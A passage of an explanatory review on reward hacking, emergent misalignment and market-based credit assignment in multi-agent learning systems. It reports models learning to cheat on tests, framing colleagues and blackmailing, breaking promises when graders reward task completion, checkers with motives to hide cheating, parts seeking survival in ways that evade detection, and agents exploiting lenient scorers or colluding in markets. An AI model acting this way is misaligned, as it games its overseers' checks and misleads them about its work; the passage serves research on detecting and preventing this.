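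They also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards, the model described cheating favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without this preparation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's statements about its conduct are therefore poor evidence of the disposition that further training will give it.

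A different set of documents did influence the outcome. They described models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, an association the model did not already have. After learning to cheat, the model gave reasons based on consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents on this scale can create a new association more easily than override the existing one between cheating and wrongdoing.

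Other replications found much less misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models. They dropped two of the six tests and regraded the rest, because the original graders had counted some confused or garbled answers as misaligned. When the instructions described the cheats but prohibited them, all four models still learned to use them under most training settings.

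Their misconduct varied from test to test. One Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, trained on invented documents, framed its colleague in 65 percent of trials but behaved badly in at most 5.5 percent on each of the other three tests. Combining the documents with the instructions made the largest model less misaligned overall. Inoculation did not clearly help. In single runs of the small Olmo model, blackmail-related misconduct and framing were both most frequent with inoculation prompts.

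Golechha and colleagues suggest that a few easily memorised cheats may not change a model deeply, and that more varied ones might lead to wider misconduct. Later evidence counts against this. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat in a wide range of programming environments and also cheated in some unfamiliar ones. They still scored near zero on the six tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

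Where misconduct did spread, it appeared in situations with no programming tests to pass, so training had left a disposition that did not depend on the original score. This disposition was unlikely to be a desire for the score, since framing a colleague does not help pass tests. Golechha and colleagues propose that a model that has done bad things becomes, in effect, a bad model. Inoculation fits this explanation, because it left the cheating and the reward in place and changed only whether the cheating counted as bad. However, inoculation may not remove every effect, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment that reappears in particular contexts.

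### Does reward become what a learner pursues?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training a learner on reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. A robot that pursues tidy rooms even has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

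Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that pursue that goal. And if an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reward.

Some learning methods provably arrive at the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they need conditions no realistic agent meets, such as trying every action. His argument covers *policy-gradient* methods, which directly strengthen the tendencies behind rewarded actions. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

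The main reply is that some learners already understand how they are scored. Turner's robot starts with no concept of reward, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason early in that training about what a grader will score highly, and if this reasoning leads to reward, training strengthens it. Turner described this route in his essay and acknowledged that he had not analysed language models. He has since said that their prior knowledge makes the pursuit of reward more likely than he had thought. The comparison with evolution is also weaker for language models, because early animals had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to strengthen.

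*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds a reason why such reasoning might prevail. Narrow habits may get little reward in an unfamiliar environment, while a general tendency to work out what will be rewarded still succeeds. Varied training should therefore favour that tendency. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each kind may be enough.

This also limits Turner's example of the red object. Selection favors pursuing reward and pursuing red objects equally only while the two always occur together. If training includes red objects that give no reward, or rewards from other sources, an agent that pursues red objects gets less reward than one that pursues reward itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often training separates reward from the things that usually accompany it.

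### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the strongest claim directly, in work by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure was

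$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *R* is the share of answers in style *f*, and *G* and *D* show whether the grader and the other party prefer *f* or its opposite. A model that ignores both parties scores zero, while one that sides with the grader scores above zero. The conflict matters because a model might otherwise infer that users also want whatever the grader rewards.

Before any training to cheat, gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour on one choice of style, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on programming tasks. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training had apparently made them more responsive to graders in general.

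The gap also grew during a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It changed much less when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. A version from late in the o3 run broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When those preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. An earlier version broke it 40 percent of the time in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

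The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it dishonest. But it became mostly honest when it expected honesty to be graded, even though its documents then said that the leadership wanted the task finished.

There is good evidence that some models represent a grader and act on what they expect it to reward. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite, reports that researchers found an internal representation of the grader in the model. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

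The evidence does not show that reward is these models' final goal. A model might satisfy the grader to avoid being modified, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from valuing the grader's approval for its own sake. Breaking the promise also does not meet Turner's definition, because the model still completes the task. In a hand-picked example that comes closer, a late o3 version was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. More direct attempts to obtain reward have been rare. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether models that had learned milder kinds of gaming would go on to alter their own reward, and the models made very few attempts.

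The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. Safety training may also weaken the tendency, though one researcher in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* had the impression that it does not completely undo it. The method depends on implanted beliefs, which Jose and Stastny found can be shallow. A model that does not act on the implanted beliefs would appear indifferent to its grader even if it were not, so a small gap is harder to interpret than a large one.

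### What carries over to systems of many parts

These experiments used single models, and their results apply most directly to parts whose weights change during training. An agent with fixed weights can still pick up a habit from what it reads, but in Vaid's teams the copied cheating mostly faded once the agents could no longer see the example. Parts that share one network, like ReMA's planner and reasoner, may also share a disposition even if only one role was rewarded for it.

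In a system of many parts, a part's behavior would also depend on whose reward it pursues. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an *episode* as the set of actions that share a reward, even if they come from separate conversations. Suppose one copy of a model writes code and another checks it for cheating. A checker that seeks reward has a reason to expose the other copy if it earns its own reward for accurate reports, but a reason to stay silent if both copies are rewarded for the team's result and cheating raises it. A developer could therefore give a useful checker a reason to stop reporting cheating by changing how the system divides the reward, without changing the checker's motive.

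A part might also aim to stay in the system rather than to earn reward. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the system keeps its highest scorers, but not if developers openly offer a high reward for behaviour that would lead them to remove the part. A part that pursues immediate reward would accept the offer, while one that pursues its own survival would refuse and look better behaved. Redwood Research warns that removing the parts that accept could therefore favour the ones that are harder to detect.

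A group can behave as if it had a motive that none of its members has. Miller and Drexler argued this about government agencies. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar possibility within one model, where several narrow motives together earn the maximum reward although none of them aims at reward. The same could happen in a team of agents if a developer scores teams as in Mallen and Shlegeris's coding example, by tests passed plus a second model's rating, and keeps the best. In a winning team, one agent might write correct code, another add special cases for mistaken tests, and another rewrite comments in the style the rating model prefers. The team would seem to pursue the combined score, but no agent needs to represent that score.

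Changing the scoring would reveal the difference. If the developer announced that the rating no longer counted, the agent that rewrites comments would keep rewriting them, but over later rounds selection would replace its team with teams that spent the effort elsewhere. The team and the selection process together adapt to the score, in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Retraining the agent that adds special cases would not remove the apparent motive for long, because the developer would still keep whichever teams passed the mistaken tests.

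## Would money that cannot be created remove the problem?

Retraining individual parts does little good while the system still rewards the unwanted behaviour, so a lasting remedy has to change what the system rewards. Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* proposed doing this with a *conserved currency*, money that parts can pass on but not create.

In their version of Eurisko, a heuristic would pay for its processor time, its storage and any help from other heuristics. It would charge its own users enough to cover these costs, plus a royalty for the heuristics that had created it. Joint creators would split the royalty as agreed in advance. New money would come only from outside funders paying for finished results. The heuristics that judge other heuristics, which Lenat had to protect from change, would become investors. They would gain by backing heuristics that later earned money and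 lose by backing the rest, so they could evolve like the other heuristics.

*Markets and Computation*, a companion paper by Miller and Drexler, calls such systems *agoric*, after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of computers charge programs for storage and processor time, each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves, and the final user pays for everything. Programs cannot read or alter each other's contents. Programmers already used this rule to contain bugs, and in an agoric system it also protects property. The paper concedes that for very small transactions, keeping accounts costs more than the market's better decisions are worth, so small programs would have to group into "firms" with simpler internal rules.

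The currency alone would not have stopped H59, the Eurisko rule that listed itself as a creator of other rules' discoveries. If H59 could still do this, it would collect part of the royalties, and unlike in Eurisko, the real creators would lose what it gained. Preventing the forgery would require the other two rules: creators agree on shares in advance, and no program can alter another's records.

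### Why a closed ring goes broke

Conservation works better against the rings that Miller and Drexler expected, in which parts reward each other and do nothing else. Payments inside a group cancel out, so the group's total wealth *W* changes only by

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + I_t - T_t$$

where *I* is the group's income from outside and *T* is what it pays in tax or for processor time. A ring without customers has no outside income, so its wealth falls every round.

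Suppose parts A and B start with 100 each. In every round, A pays B 10, B pays A 8, and each pays a tax of 1.

| Round | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| 20 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 33 | 1 | 133 | 134 |

B looks successful for 33 rounds, but its gains come out of A's savings. Once A can no longer pay, B loses 1 a round until its money is gone. In Eurisko, two such heuristics could have kept raising each other's Worth until both reached the maximum.

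Without the tax, two parts that paid each other equal amounts could pass the same 200 back and forth forever. Conservation of money keeps the pair from growing richer this way, but only the tax eliminates them, by draining the money they have.

A ring can survive if one member has a customer outside it. If A earned 3 a round from that customer, its wealth would stay at 100 while B's grew by 1 a round. Miller and Drexler accept that a productive part may support an unproductive one. They expect competition to correct this, because a rival that did A's work without paying B could charge less, though the system would first have to produce such a rival.

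Free riders in Holland's classifier systems had an income from outside the system, because every rule active when a reward arrived shared it. Conserving money does not affect that income, so the system must also specify which rules are entitled to it.

### How the Hayek machine works

In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed learning systems that conserved money, which *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes as the first to do so. Agents in these systems could still steal from one another. Baum and Durdanovic combined conservation with strict ownership in their Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

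The machine's agents are small computer programs, each with its own wealth. They work on a problem, the "world", which has one owner at a time. Before each step, every agent runs its program on a copy of the world and estimates how much the result would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner, takes over the world and carries out its actions. It then keeps any outside reward and collects the winning bid from the next auction. Its wealth therefore changes by

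$$\Delta W_t = r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t$$

where *b<sub>t</sub>* is its own bid, *r<sub>t</sub>* the outside reward and *b<sub>t+1</sub>* the next winner's bid. The owner can also bid. If it wins, it pays itself, so no other agent can force it to sell.

Suppose a task pays 10 and takes three auctions. One agent clears away misplaced blocks, a second stacks the right ones, and a third declares the task finished.

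| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearer | 4, which leaves the system | 7 from the stacker | +3 |
| 2 | Stacker | 7 to the clearer | 9 from the closer | +2 |
| 3 | Closer | 9 to the stacker | 10 from outside | +1 |

The payments between agents cancel, so the three gains add up to 6, the reward of 10 minus the first bid of 4. The clearer earns the most, although it acts long before the reward arrives and never observes it.

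To collect the reward, an agent has to buy the whole world, which a rule in Holland's systems does not have to do. If the agent pays 9.5 in the third auction and its action cuts the reward to 8, it loses 1.5, so it bears all of the damage it caused.

Wealth also determines which agents reproduce. An agent with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy that sum. The copy then pays its creator a tenth of its profits plus a small fixed amount. Every agent pays a tax on the number of instructions it runs. The system removes an agent when its wealth falls below the starting sum and returns what remains to its creator, so the creator loses money on a copy that fails.

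### What ownership is supposed to guarantee

Baum and Durdanovic claim that a new agent can make money only by raising the total income from the world, provided that everything belongs to some agent, all trade is voluntary, and money is conserved. They also assume that agents are rational, meaning that they accept only profitable trades. Under these assumptions, any money the new agent gains must come from outside the system, because money cannot be created and no other agent will accept a loss.

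The claim is slightly too strong, because it holds only if existing agents already bid the full value of the world. In the example, a copy of the closer could bid 9.5 and earn 0.5, even though the task would still pay 10. The original closer would lose its profit of 1, and the stacker would receive the other 0.5. This exception is harmless, because such newcomers push the price towards 10 and so pass more of the reward back to the agents that prepared for it.

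Mistaken buyers are a more serious problem. An agent can profit by making the world look more valuable than it is, if another agent pays the apparent value. Baum and Durdanovic reply that irrational agents lose money and disappear. But a buyer that cannot tell good states from bad ones can break even by paying the average value for both. It therefore survives, as do the agents that sell it worthless states. Westerdale's freeloading rule *h* depended on such a buyer.

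### What the Hayek machine achieved

The main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard puzzle in AI research. One stack of coloured blocks serves as a template, and blocks of the same colours are spread over three other stacks. The system has to move blocks one at a time until one of these stacks matches the template, then declare that it has finished. A correct copy of *n* blocks earns *n*, and anything else earns nothing.

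In the best run, Baum and Durdanovic's system solved almost 90 percent of problems with 200 blocks in the template and three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, each making tens of moves. The population had settled into specialists much like those in the example above. A few agents cleared wrong blocks, about a thousand tried different ways of stacking, and others declared the task finished.

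The 200-block result depended on a hand-written function that counted how many blocks at the bottom of the stack were already correct. The table shows each method's results with and without that function.

| Method | Count supplied? | Size of template solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine, best run | Yes | 200 blocks, almost 90% of the time |
| Hayek machine | No | about 50 blocks |
| Hayek machine with an added random instruction | No | 20 blocks after a week |
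| Neural network | Yes | 8 blocks |
| Neural network | No | 4 blocks |

The system with the random instruction discovered the exact counting function, but its version ran about a hundred times slower than the supplied one. The neural networks had an easier task, because the experimenters told them when the stack was complete. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs by mutation and recombination, did no better than the networks.

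The gap is large enough to be meaningful despite some doubts about the comparison, though Baum and Durdanovic built and tuned the rival systems themselves. They also mention a planning program that solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes, but it knew the goal in advance, and its problems started with every block lying free on the table.

Results on other problems were more modest. On the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, the machine solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles across all runs, but never more than nine in a single run. Genetic programming solved none. On Rubik's cube, the machine got about halfway and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation.

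### What happened when the rules were broken

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the machine with its economic rules broken. When agents could create money, they learned to do that and stopped cooperating on the task. The extra money came from outside funds given to new agents in some runs, and in others from programming errors, which the agents exploited more than once. The errors are good evidence because nobody had planned them as a test, although Baum and Durdanovic give no figures for these runs. When the tax was too high, agents lost money too quickly and the population collapsed into essentially random programs.

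To test property rights, the winner of each auction was chosen at random, with chances proportional to the bids, so an owner could lose the world to a lower bidder. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

However, this control changes more than ownership. If one agent bids 20 and a hundred others bid 10 each, the highest bidder wins only about 2 percent of auctions. Because a long task needs many good choices in a row, the system would perform badly even if no agent exploited the weaker rights. The runs in which agents created money are therefore better evidence for the economic argument, despite the lack of figures.

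Another experiment tested something close to Miller and Drexler's royalties. Some agents specialised in writing or modifying other agents and received part of the profits those agents made. After a week, this system performed 30 to 50 percent better than one that replaced the creators' work with random mutation, so the creators had learned something useful. But creating agents this way took so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simple version without creators.

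### What money leaves unsolved

Miller and Drexler listed four problems that would remain in a market of programs: fraud, monopoly, economy-wide fluctuations and the supply of public goods. A conserved currency prevents none of them. To ban fraud, for instance, the system would have to understand every promise that one program could make to another. Miller and Drexler thought the only essential and practical anti-fraud law was a ban on using another program's trademark. Buyers would have to detect other kinds of fraud themselves.

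A public good benefits those who do not pay for it as well as those who do. If every part of a learning system can read a useful fact about the task for free, that fact is a public good, and the part that discovered it earns nothing from most of the parts that use it. Miller and Drexler suggest selling services based on the information rather than the information itself, but they think a market cannot handle true public goods. Baum and Durdanovic also imagined agents trading information but had not found a way to make it work.

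Under strict ownership, an owner that can always outbid others by paying itself may keep the world without doing anything useful. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) suggest charging the owner a small rent at each step and dividing the world into separate goods, so that many agents can work at once and none has to value the whole. But pricing many interdependent goods is often intractable, and it is unclear how to divide a world that agents can only partly observe.

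The Hayek machine was also hard to reproduce. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that a later version could solve stacks of any height with five rules. Kwee and colleagues tried to reproduce that version. When they supplied the five rules by hand, the system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems, but it typically stalled at about five blocks when it had to discover the rules. They wrote that keeping the machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

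Their version differed from the original by giving each agent one rule instead of several, paying the same reward for every size of problem, and adjusting bids with an additional learning method. Any of these changes might have caused the failure. But a method that works only with careful tuning offers less protection than the simple accounting argument implies. Even with the five correct rules in place, letting agents have offspring slowed progress, probably because newcomers automatically outbid established agents and disrupted their work.

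Neural networks then came to dominate machine learning, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh now describe market-based designs as promising but underexplored. Baum and Durdanovic's account of the Hayek machine's limits suggests one reason. Prices can help a system decide which parts to keep but not how to improve them, so the Hayek machine had to find each useful program by trial and error. A neural network can adjust all its weights at once in the direction that reduces its error.

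### Auctions among neural networks

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. Each agent in the system has one fixed action and a neural network that learns how much to bid for the right to perform it. The system uses a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single such auction, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, so it doesn't need to guess what others will bid.

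Linking such auctions in a chain can create money. Suppose the two highest bids are 100 and 5. If the previous winner receives 100 and the new winner pays 5, the other 95 is new money. The new winner can raise its bid without paying more, which inflates the value of the previous action. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

Chang and colleagues' solution was to give every agent a clone with the same action. Both clones value the world equally, so when each bids its true value, the two highest bids are equal and no money is created. They proved that truthful bidding is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. In that equilibrium, the highest bidder is always the agent whose action is best for the whole system.

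The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but agents may settle into a bad one. For example, suppose the world is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, and the first bids 100 while the second bids 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by bidding over 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither has a reason to change its bid, even though the agent that values the world less is the one acting. Clones make this less likely, because an agent then faces a rival that values the world as much as it does.

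One experiment separated the effects of competition and conserved money. Agents had to move right along a row of six positions to earn a reward of 0.8 at the end. Without conservation, the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right, even when both had clones. With conservation but no clones, bids fell almost to zero because winners had little reason to pay more, so hardly any of the reward reached the earlier moves. Conservation helped only when agents also had clones to compete with, and the system learned fastest with both.

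The cloned system also adapted faster than a single network when the goal of a navigation task changed. But these were small problems with ready-made actions, and the agents only had to learn their bids.

### Economies of language-model agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the Hayek machine with agents that can write and reason. All agents use the same language model with fixed weights, but each has its own instructions for when to act and what to do. The highest bidder acts and pays the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act receives the reward for the result. Agents also pay rent. The system writes variations on rich agents' instructions and corrected versions of bankrupt agents' instructions.

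Each agent could use only one of four tools to answer a set of financial research questions. The table compares the average and best scores of different versions with those of a single agent that had all four tools.

| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Without auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Without variations on rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
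| Without corrections of bankrupt agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

The economy beat the single agent on average, but auctions account for only 4.5 points, and producing new agents mattered far more. On mathematics problems, the economy averaged 43.9, compared with 51.9 for a single agent that was free to solve whole problems. Qi and colleagues emphasise the economy's best run, which scored 57.0.

Qi and colleagues found that fixed bids worked best. A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, which guarantees it one trial, and then never changes its bid. If the bid is too high, the agent eventually goes broke. Bids chosen by the language model worked less well, as did bids proportional to wealth. They relate this result to Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles, one form of the fluctuations that Miller and Drexler worried about.

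The system does not fully conserve money, so strict conservation cannot explain its good results. Each new agent receives starting wealth, and the published procedure shows no deduction from a parent. Agents in the original Hayek machine learned to exploit money that entered this way.

Qi and colleagues also analysed collusion. An agent acting alone goes broke if it bids more than its work is worth, but payments between members of a cartel cancel out. The cartel survives as long as it does not lose money overall to outsiders, and it may even become a monopoly. This is the ring from the earlier example with a paying customer added. In a partial test of monopoly, they added an agent with all four tools to the financial economy. Its lineage grew briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while the specialists continued to multiply.

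### How markets of AI agents have failed

Other researchers have put language-model agents into ordinary markets, where they trade for separate owners. The Hayek machine's guarantee assumes that agents trade sensibly, and these experiments show how well today's models do so, although the agents are not parts of one learning system.

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms sold the same product for a simulated year. Each firm started with 500 in cash, paid 1 for every unit and 2 a day in overheads, and left the market when its cash ran out. Customers compared three firms and bought from the cheapest.

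| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Firms run by Gemini undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Most went bankrupt, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times cost. The firms could not create money, but that prevented neither the price war nor the monopoly. The results come from only three runs per condition, but the differences between models are large.

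Instructing firms to keep prices above cost helped when customers compared few firms. When customers compared all five, the price war got worse, and more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all the firms had this instruction.

Poor judgement by buyers also rewards the wrong behaviour. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues had language-model agents buy meals and services for simulated customers. The best models came close to the ideal result when a perfect search supplied three suitable sellers. But buyers strongly preferred the first offer they received, which unintentionally made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. Showing buyers 100 search results instead of 3 lowered customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may choose better.

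Language models also struggle in the *double auction*, a market in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. Human traders usually reach the competitive price quickly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language-model agents approach that price less reliably than human markets. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) warns that a few colluding sellers can have a large effect on prices. Karten and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which competing models formed price cartels without being instructed to.

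Karten and colleagues also tested fraud in a used-car market with twelve sellers. One dishonest agent controlled several of them and advertised poor cars as good ones. When buyers' ratings ruined one identity's reputation, the agent dropped it and opened another with a fresh rating. With three false identities, the fraud took less than 5 percent of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, and buyers made fewer purchases overall. With six, instructing buyers to check prices and reputations against the descriptions cut the fraudulent share by about 30 percent.

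Miller and Drexler's ban on forging trademarks would not have stopped this agent, because it never used another seller's name. It profited because a new name cost nothing and came with a good reputation. In the Hayek machine, a parent must pay for each new agent out of its own wealth, so replacing a failed identity would cost money.

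## What can be done without a market?

Designers can alter how a system sets its scores, or which changes it keeps, without introducing money. Lenat, for example, moved the heuristics that did the judging into a protected layer, where the other heuristics could not rewrite them. A market relies instead on buyers to judge what they pay for, and fraud in the used-car market shows how badly that can fail.

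### Keeping the judge out of reach

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler objected that a protected layer prevents parasites only if it holds everything that assigns value. If any part that assigns value stays outside the layer, a heuristic can still gain by rewriting that part. But protecting all such parts leaves much of the system unable to improve. AM had already been limited in this way because it could not change its heuristics.

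Miller and Drexler proposed freezing only the final judgement and leaving it to the outside funder who pays for finished results, so that the judges inside the system could evolve. Similarly, a customer can pay for a working program without judging each of the programmer's drafts. Miller and Drexler used payments to pass the reward back to the inner judges, but a designer can separate a fixed final test from changeable inner judges in any system.

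Designers of recent self-improving systems have divided their code in roughly this way.

| System | What agents can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own code and tools | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents and the procedure that proposes changes |
| HyperAgents, main experiments | Also the procedure that proposes changes | The language model, the tests and the choice of parents |
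| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, notes and the procedure that proposes changes | Scoring programs, hidden test data, records, budget and the rule for accepting changes |

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its procedure for proposing changes fixed, as well as its scoring. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes the procedure used on the Polyglot problems. A separate language model read an agent's log from a problem the agent had failed, including the results of hidden tests, and suggested a general improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite this procedure too. The gains on programming were only comparable to the older system's, but procedures that had evolved on the tasks of reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also worked well for improving agents that grade mathematical solutions.

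Freezing the procedure therefore held the system back outside programming, as Miller and Drexler would have expected. But the procedure does not assign scores, so this result is not a reason to let agents edit their judge. The experiments in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) also kept the model, the scoring and the choice of parents fixed.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a stricter boundary in a system that searches for solutions to open research problems. The protected part of the system records every tool call itself instead of relying on an agent's report. H59 and agent 114 both cheated by changing a record, so a protected layer has to contain both the judges and the records they read.

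Agents in this system can propose changes to their own prompts and tools. The protected part accepts a change only if scores on familiar and held-out tasks fall by no more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. A person reviews any gain above 0.3. A sudden jump like H59's would trigger this review, but a series of small gains would not. If the system compares each version only with the one before it, ten accepted changes could together lower scores by 0.3.

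In six days in October 2026, the system improved on four published records in quantum information, so it could make useful discoveries with fixed scoring programs. Agents could not alter these programs, but they exploited lenient ones four times, usually within one round. In three further runs, an agent wrote the scoring program. The system tested the program on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to fool it, and a third checked the final result without seeing the program. One of these programs still scored solutions in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught the mistake.

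The rule for accepting changes has had little testing, because the agents tried only once to adopt a set of notes they had written for themselves, and the attempt failed on cost. Ganesan also reports that several results depended decisively on changes made by hand. Some of these changes were to the protected part, so that part did evolve, but through a person's edits, as Lenat's had.

Repeated selection on a fixed test may also favour agents that suit its tasks in particular, as *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns. The paper asks whether agents could decide which changes to keep without such tests, but this would return the judging to the agents, which benefit from the result.

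Another problem with testing only the finished result is that it gives one number for the whole system and no way to divide it among the parts. Miller and Drexler's design used money to do this.

### Paying each part for the difference it makes

One way to divide the result is to ask what the system would have achieved without each part. A part's *difference reward* is

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

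where *z* stands for what all the parts do, *G* is the system's result, and *z<sub>−i</sub>* is the same situation with part *i* removed.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, gave the condition that such a reward should meet: when one part changes what it does, its reward should rise exactly when the system's result rises. They call a system *factored* if every part's reward *g<sub>i</sub>* meets this condition. Formally, for any two situations *z* and *z′* that differ only in what part *i* does,

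$$g_i(z) > g_i(z') \iff G(z) > G(z')$$

The proof that difference rewards qualify takes two lines. Removing part *i* makes the two situations identical, so the subtracted terms are equal and cancel:

$$D_i(z) - D_i(z') = G(z) - G(z')$$

The part's reward and the system's result therefore always change by the same amount.

Rule B cut rule A's reward from 100 to 80 but still collected 40, because the two rules split what was left. Rule B's difference reward is 80 − 100 = −20, so it would lose strength every time it joined in.

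The proof requires only that the subtracted term does not depend on what part *i* does. Subtracting nothing also meets this condition and gives an ordinary team reward, but that reward is much noisier. In the earlier example of ten agents rewarded for their total number of successes, subtracting the total without a given agent leaves only that agent's own success, so it can learn as fast as it would alone. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees there can see how their own work affects the share price.

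They tested these rewards on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Sixty agents choose which nights of the week to visit a bar, and a night with *y* visitors adds

$$y\,e^{-y/c}$$

to the total, so empty and crowded nights both add little. In the version with one visit a week, *c* is 3 and the best number of visitors is three. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and crowds the other 42 into the seventh, where they add almost nothing.

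If visitors split each night's value equally, this arrangement is unstable. An agent on the crowded night gets about 0 but could get 0.26 by joining a group of three. With difference rewards, it would get −0.05 for the same move, because a fourth visitor lowers that night's value from 1.10 to 1.05. It therefore does better to stay.

Wolpert and Tumer tested six versions of the problem, averaging 20 runs of each. The team reward did poorly on all six, while difference rewards did well, declining slightly when agents had to attend more nights. To calculate the difference, the most reliable method replaced the agent's choice with an average one instead of removing the agent. Difference rewards were also easy to compute here, because each agent needed to know only how many visitors came on its own night.

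According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a system generally cannot be factored and also make every agent's reward depend on that agent alone, so some noise from other agents' actions remains. If the value of one agent's work depends on what another agent does, the first agent's difference reward must depend on it too.

### Estimating what would have happened

In the bar problem, a formula gives the result, so anyone can calculate what it would have been without a given agent. A team of language-model agents has no such formula, so finding this out requires running the task again without that agent. Deleting the agent's messages from the record is not enough, because other agents' replies were based on them.

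Li and colleagues removed their "thinker" by having the "solver" answer alone. They could not do the same for the solver, because the team gives no answer without it. The modest gains required extra runs, and they did not equalise the added computation when comparing their method with a shared reward.

The same paper also tests a method that needs less computation, in which two agents rate themselves and each other. An outside check of the answer gives both agents +1 or −1, and the ratings shift this by at most 0.2. The ratings determine only each agent's share, so equal praise for both cancels out. If the answer is wrong, the agent with the larger share receives a larger penalty. These rules limit what the agents could gain by praising each other. On a set of 500 mathematical problems, teams trained this way scored between 0 and 1.4 points above those trained with a shared reward.

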